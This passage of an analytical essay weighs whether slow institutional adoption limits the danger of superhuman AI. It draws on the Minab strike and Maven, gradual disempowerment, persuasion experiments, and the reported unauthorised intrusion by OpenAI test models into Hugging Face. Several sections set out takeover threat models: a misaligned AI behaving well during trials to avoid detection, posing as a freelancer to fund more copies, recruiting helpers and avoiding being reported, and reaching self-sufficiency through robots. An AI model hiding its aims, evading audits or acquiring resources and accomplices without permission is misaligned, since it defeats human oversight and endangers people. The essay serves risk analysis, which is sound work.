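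All of these accounts could be partly true. An old record could have passed through Maven to officers who dismissed the warnings. The Pentagon's investigation might settle how much each step contributed, but the Pentagon had not released the findings by November 26. An official quoted by Egypt Independent said that Central Command, which ran the campaign, received them in April, and attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed more examination. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to hold them back until after the November elections.

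The strike is evidence about what happens when an institution relies on a fast system and has little time to check the results. No account suggests that Maven had aims of its own, so the strike is not evidence of misalignment.

Faster targeting leaves less time to review each target. If 100 reviewers each work eight hours a day, they can spend eight hours on each target when there are 100 a day, but only 48 minutes when there are 1,000. Even if their error rate stays at two in 1,000, a campaign against 13,000 targets produces 26 mistakes, and the rate will probably rise as reviewers hurry. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

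Part of the institution was also too slow. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note that the building was a school, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency was late in replacing an old database. The strikes went ahead without accurate records, so this weak link did not hold them back the way weak links hold back production. A slow step limits harm only if people have to wait for it, and commanders in a hurry could skip this one.

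Better AI could prevent some of these mistakes, for example by comparing each target with public maps and sending any mismatches to a person to check. The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has since announced an initiative for similar AI agents. Such agents might well save lives, but they would also make the military more dependent on AI.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of society through many separate decisions to rely on AI. No AI system would need to plot against anyone. Their argument has six steps:

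1. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
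5. Loss of influence spreads. A company that makes its money with AI can use some of it to lobby for laws that favour AI.
6. If people lose influence in all these systems together, they may become unable to command resources or even to meet their basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Kulveit and colleagues note that US workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and that consumers account for about 70% of spending. Companies need people as workers and customers, and governments need them as taxpayers and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people in the security services who could refuse to cooperate.

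Google's departure from Maven is a small example of this kind of influence. Google left the project after protests that included its own employees, because it needed those employees. Maven continued because Palantir was willing to do the work, but the Pentagon lost a partner. A company whose AI wrote most of its code would have less to fear from a staff revolt. Soldiers could lose influence in the same way, because automation would leave fewer people in a position to object. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system handles the remaining steps up to firing. In trials, a soldier gave approval on a phone or tablet.

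The third step of gradual disempowerment requires institutions across much of the economy to replace their staff with AI, because one hospital or ministry that does so barely changes how much a country needs its people. Slow institutions would delay this harm, perhaps by decades, so it is one of the best cases for the claim that slow adoption limits the danger of superhuman AI.

The protection is incomplete, however. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills once they believe AI will soon make those skills worthless, so some of the loss could begin before AI takes over the work. They also present a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete. Voters in that world would have little reason to object while they still had the most power to do so. Competition also weakens the protection, because a company that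 insists on close human oversight may lose to one that doesn't.

The argument also applies to near-human AI, because an employer needs only a system that does the job about as well and more cheaply. If it is right, near-human AI is more dangerous than it looks, and the gap in risk between it and superhuman AI is smaller. But superhuman AI would still be riskier. People keep some bargaining power as long as a few essential tasks need them, and superhuman AI would take over more of those tasks. Keeping a person in charge would also become a greater disadvantage, since the person's decisions would be slower and worse than the AI's.

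Pensioners do little paid work but have considerable political influence through their votes and savings, which is a fair objection to the idea that influence depends only on work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could stay rich through investments or public payments while losing their say in how the economy runs. But pensioners live in countries that still need other people to work and keep order, and no country has yet tried to preserve democracy when it needed hardly anyone to do either.

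The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an earlier account in *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the aims of AI systems do diverge from people's. Institutions train AI to improve whatever they can measure. A police force that wants less crime, for example, might train an AI to reduce reported crime, which the AI could do by discouraging people from reporting it. The measured results would look good for years while the institution got further from its real goal. Christiano also describes systems that come to seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do its job well to gain more authority, until a crisis gave it reason to stop cooperating.

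The Iran campaign shows how easily a measure can replace a goal, even without misaligned AI. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By July the US commander had reported that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. People had chosen this measure and could see that it was failing. Christiano worries that AI would get better at producing the right numbers, and that people would find it harder to notice what those numbers didn't measure.

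### Whether a trial period exposes the fault

Delay protects people from a misaligned system if they use the time to discover the fault. Some faults show up in ordinary use. A widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool had no goals that hiding its failures would serve, and doctors could compare its predictions with what happened to their patients.

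A misaligned AI that understood its situation might behave well throughout the trial. Suppose that in any month there is a chance p that it does something revealing. After n months, the chance that people have discovered the fault is

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table's values for p, 5% for a near-human system and 0.2% for a superhuman one, are only illustrative. The superhuman system would be better at telling a test from real use, and its reviewers would be less able to judge its work.

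| Length of trial | Discovery of a misaligned near-human AI | Discovery of a misaligned superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 46% | 2% |
| 5 years | 95% | 11% |
| 10 years | 99.8% | 21% |

If one system in ten is misaligned to begin with, five years without an incident reduce the chance of misalignment to about 0.5% for the near-human system, but only to 9% for the superhuman one. The institution therefore learns much less about the superhuman system from the same wait. A superhuman system might also get a shorter trial, because its results would be more impressive and a rival might already be using it, and in a war, institutions might not wait for the trial to end.

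These figures depend entirely on the assumption that greater ability makes the fault harder to see. But researchers might learn to detect hidden aims from a model's inner workings, or use AI systems they already trust to examine new ones, and p would then rise. Delay is useful for developing such methods as well as for watching the system at work. A hospital that puts off buying a superhuman AI doesn't itself improve these methods, but it gives researchers more time to develop them before they are needed.

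### Limiting what an adopted system can do

Institutions can also protect themselves without knowing an AI system's true goals. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a world in which people and organisations keep control, and a growing share of human work is controlling AI. An institution can audit a system's decisions, divide authority so that no single system can act alone, and keep decisions reversible. These limits apply to a superhuman system too. If it can only recommend purchases below $10,000, for instance, it needs someone else's help to do much damage.

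Audits are better at catching habitual bad decisions than rare betrayals. Suppose auditors recheck a random 10% of decisions and recognise every bad one they check. If a system makes ten bad decisions, they have a 65% chance of catching at least one. If it makes a single bad decision at the worst possible moment, they have a 10% chance of catching it, and may do so too late. Auditors will also fail to recognise some bad decisions if the system is much better at the work than they are. Other institutions learn little from an audit if its findings stay secret, as those of the Minab investigation have so far.

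Dividing authority helps only if the parties use different information and are willing to say no. At Minab, analysts, software and commanders may all have relied on the same old record, in which case a second approval would have added little. A separate office with its own satellite images and the power to stop a strike would have been a more useful check. It would also have slowed the campaign, so commanders under pressure might resist it.

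Reversibility varies more by field. A bank can often recover a mistaken payment, and a hospital can go back to its old appointment system, but nobody can undo a missile strike. Institutions could therefore give AI wide authority over decisions they can undo and very little over those they can't. This is probably the best of the three protections against a fault nobody has noticed, because it limits the damage from the first mistake.

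Over time, though, adoption may become hard to reverse. Experienced staff leave, and an institution that trusts its AI has little reason to train replacements. An army that wanted the option to switch Maven off would have to keep teaching analysts to plan strikes without it, and pay for that training even in years when nothing went wrong.

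## Misaligned AI that acts without permission

A misaligned AI might act before an institution trusts it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Nobody had authorised this, so it did not depend on institutional adoption. The incident does not show that an AI could hold lasting power, which would take much more than access to another company's network.

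Such a system would skip the approvals, retraining and reorganisation that slow ordinary users of AI. It would still need computers, money, people to help it and machines that can act on the physical world. Roughly, the usual bottlenecks would apply to these as follows:

| Need | Regulation | Organisations | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Weak: renting a server takes little more than an account and a payment | Weak, unless the owner notices | Strong: chips and electricity are scarce |
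| Money | Moderate: banks check who their customers are | Weak: many clients hire strangers online | Moderate: the AI starts with nothing |
| Human help | Moderate: helpers risk prosecution | Weak for a few helpers, strong for a large workforce | Weak: a few wages cost little |
| Machines and factories | Strong: large factories need permits | Strong: workers carry much of the know-how in their heads | Strong: mines, factories and power stations take years to build |

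### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that AI would not have to be superhuman to overpower humanity. He asks whether AI systems would win if they worked together, and leaves aside why they might try. The systems he imagines can do what a person can do from a computer, and would have the advantage because there would be so many of them.

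Training a model takes far more computation than running it, so a company that had just trained such an AI could use the same chips to run a huge number of copies. Karnofsky adapts estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra. In his version, training takes 10³⁰ operations, and each copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, and could do research to fit more copies on each chip. The number depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Cotra's central estimate is ten times higher, which would leave about 30 million copies after the same training run, though Karnofsky notes that using all of Cotra's central assumptions would make the total larger.

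Karnofsky thinks that if people tried to switch off the servers, so many capable AIs would probably find a way to keep running, for instance by having human allies rent property and servers in their own names. He expects some warning signs, but compares the situation to a revolution, in which people can go from keeping quiet to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of winning.

If this argument holds, the difference in risk shrinks because near-human AI is already dangerous. Suppose superhuman AI had a 20% chance of taking over within ten years. The difference would be five percentage points if near-human AI had a 15% chance, and almost 20 points if it had a 0.1% chance. But people would be far safer in the second case for as long as they had only near-human AI. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's argument could agree that superhuman AI is not much riskier, and conclude that people need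 strong defences before it arrives.

Having many copies also makes a secret harder to keep. If each of 300 million copies had a one-in-a-million chance each day of doing something revealing, there would be about 300 incidents a day. Karnofsky allows for scattered incidents but expects people to keep using AI, and they might if each incident looked like an ordinary fault. He also assumes the copies would coordinate, without explaining why they would share an aim or trust one another. A superhuman system could do the same work with fewer copies and fewer slips, so some difference in risk would remain even if he is right about near-human AI.

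Slow adoption might even increase this risk. Karnofsky describes a world in which people restrict human-level AI to a tiny part of the available computing power. A single AI that escaped would find plenty of chips to rent and little competition for them, a situation the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". This requires a lot of idle chips, but AI companies are currently short of them, so an unsanctioned AI would have to outbid paying customers. If adoption were slow because few firms wanted AI, companies would also build fewer data centres. Shulman's description best fits a world in which people build the data centres first and then decide to limit their use for AI.

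### Earning money to grow

Money is probably one of the easier things for such a system to get. A reader of Understanding AI, a newsletter by the journalist Timothy B. Lee, points out that people can already earn a living from remote jobs and use the money to hire others in cities they will never visit. An AI that posed as a freelancer could do the same. Its clients would not need to have adopted AI or to know they were hiring one, so slow adoption would barely limit its income.

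A more capable AI would increase its number of copies faster. Suppose a system starts with 100 copies and spends all its profits on computing power to run more. If its profits let it add 1% more copies each day, it would reach 300 million in about four years. A more capable system that earned enough to add 10% a day would take about five months. In practice, the shortage of chips would limit both, and somebody would probably notice the large server rentals long before that.

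### Persuading people to help

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI acting without permission would find it hard to recruit accomplices, and making it more capable would not make this much easier.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a person, typically for about 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion compared with a chat about something unrelated.

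| Persuader | Average shift, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |

No debater or member of the public had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average, even though the researchers paid bonuses for success and let the debaters choose the topics. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

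This is evidence against the idea that trained people already persuade about as well as anyone could. It does not directly refute the prediction, though, because changing one's mind about a policy or giving away a few pence is hardly acting against one's own interests. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, raises a similar objection to the donations and judges that AI's overall persuasive ability is still between that of an ordinary person and an ordinary professional.

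AI's persuasive advantage over elite debaters seems to come from writing more and writing faster. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, and participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. Near-human AI can already produce claims in bulk, so these experiments give little reason to think that a smarter system would persuade people much better.

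The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months. Fading would matter much more to an AI that needed people's loyalty for years than to one that wanted a single favour from a stranger.

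Hidden persuasion changes opinions much less than open argument does. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make users sit through an open argument.

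Election campaigns have had the same trouble getting people to listen. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) finds no sign that AI changed many votes in the US midterms. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and only 1.7% replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

At those rates, an unsanctioned AI that contacted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies, and between 170 and 340 people would keep talking for at least an hour. That would be a poor result for an election campaign, but quite a good one if the AI needed ten helpers.

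It might also recruit people without manipulating them. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that the easiest way to persuade someone is to find an action that benefits both sides and explain the benefit truthfully. A technician who accepts a well-paid contract to look after some servers does nothing against their own interests, as far as they know. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, even if correct, doesn't cover this kind of persuasion. Binder expects sufficiently intelligent AI to be far better than people at finding such deals, so this is one way a superhuman system could recruit more effectively than the systems in the experiments.

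### The difficulty of building an army in secret

Lee answered Karnofsky in a comment on Understanding AI, asking how an AI would build an army even if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers. A large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in rich countries, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory is for. Workers with the right skills would realise they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government.

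On a deserted island, the AI would have no neighbours, but it would have to build a port and an airport before it could start on the factories, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small hidden workshops could produce small arms, but not the heavy equipment for a global war. Lee concedes that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't, but he expects the authorities to notice and stop any such project long before it becomes a global threat.

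In this case the rules that slow honest companies would slow a misaligned AI too, because it would need a visible site and a large staff. The size of the staff matters most. Suppose each person who learns the purpose of a project might report it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is then:

| People who learn the purpose | If each has a 1% chance of reporting it | If each has a 0.1% chance |
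|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | Almost zero | 0.005% |

A superhuman AI might choose its helpers so well that the chance of each one reporting it fell from 1% to 0.1%. That would modestly improve its chance of staying secret with 20 helpers and greatly improve it with 1,000. With 10,000 helpers, someone would almost certainly report it either way. Greater ability would therefore help the AI more if it also found a plan that needed fewer people.

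Lee's objection is weaker against an AI that uses equipment people have already built. Karnofsky suggests that AI might be operating drones and other military equipment by then, which would make it much easier to defend territory. Lee agrees that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them, and he proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. The military danger depends on armies choosing to adopt AI, so slow adoption would reduce it. A biological weapon would also need far fewer people than an army, though it would still take materials and practical skill.

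### Robots, repairs and know-how

Robots could eventually replace some of the human helpers. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate when AI could become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their machines could keep growing in number even if every person died. To do this, they would need to run mines, power stations and chip factories. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

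Part of their disagreement is about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks the main problem is that robots' brains aren't good enough yet, as was the case with self-driving cars. Google DeepMind has shown videos of general-purpose robots coping with small changes around them, and Cotra expects this technology to improve noticeably within a couple of years. Lee is more concerned about robots' bodies. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can move very precisely, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is of little use. His favourite example is a simple delivery robot that drives along pavements at four miles an hour. Six years ago it seemed ready to spread everywhere, but it still hasn't, although the company that makes it has grown a lot.

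Lee also warns that reliability is hard to forecast. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but predicting when it would reach 99.99% proved very difficult. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.99% per step, it does so 99% of the time.

The number of robots and their durability also matter. Cotra believes that manufacturers build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they built 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years and more than 160 million after 14. A million robots would need about 143,000 repairs a day if each broke down once a week, but about 550 if each broke down once every five years.

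The AI would also have to know things that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know the settings and faults of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on much of this knowledge because automating chip production is profitable. AI might also become good enough at learning that it could start a new job badly and improve by trial and error.

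Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the world's AI systems running. An AI that destroyed the economy today would soon lose electricity and spare parts. An AI that understood this would have a reason to wait while people installed robots that could replace them, and slow adoption would make that wait longer. Slow adoption therefore helps protect people from an AI that wants to outlast humanity. It protects them less from an AI that misjudges how much it needs them, or that can achieve its aim before the power fails. It also wouldn't stop an AI that kept people alive and working under its direction. Lee thinks AI could in principle run a society by directing people who wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots can do everything people can at a reasonable cost, though he doubts that people would put up with it.

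### Where greater ability would help

People who worry about superhuman AI have an answer to each of these physical limits. A system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them. If people needed 100 week-long trials, it might need only ten and finish in ten weeks instead of almost two years. But a test that has to run for five years, as some drug trials do, would still take five years.

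A superhuman system might also find substitutes. Lee suggests that robots with clumsy hands could still do most jobs if somebody redesigned the machines around them to have bigger knobs. Cotra considers a more radical possibility, that superintelligent AI could direct people and robots to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, avoiding most of the present supply chain. Cotra and Lee disagree about how quickly AI could invent something like that, and no experiment has yet shown who is right. Lee accepts that clever enough AI would probably work something out, but thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere close to building a bird that lands on a branch.

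Until it had such substitutes, the AI could recruit people to do the physical work. A superhuman system would probably differ most from a near-human one in its ability to recruit people, hide, make money and get into other computers. These tasks depend mainly on planning, writing and judging people, and the AI could do them without owning any factories. Near-human AI can attempt them too, but one mistake may expose it, so a lower error rate would help a lot.

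Greater ability would help an AI least with work that needs large sites, heavy materials and thousands of people. It could plan a mine better, for example, but people would still have to dig it. If lasting power required such work, superhuman AI might be only somewhat more dangerous than near-human AI for many years, but the difference could be very large if a few dozen helpers and existing machines were enough.

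It is therefore useful to know how many people an AI would need. Cotra would like researchers to map the mines, factories and power stations behind today's AI, count the people who keep them running and track how that count changes. Cotra thinks a takeover would become much easier once the count fell to a few thousand or a few hundred, because a small group of willing or coerced people could then be enough. The count will fall as ordinary companies automate, even if no AI ever acts without permission.
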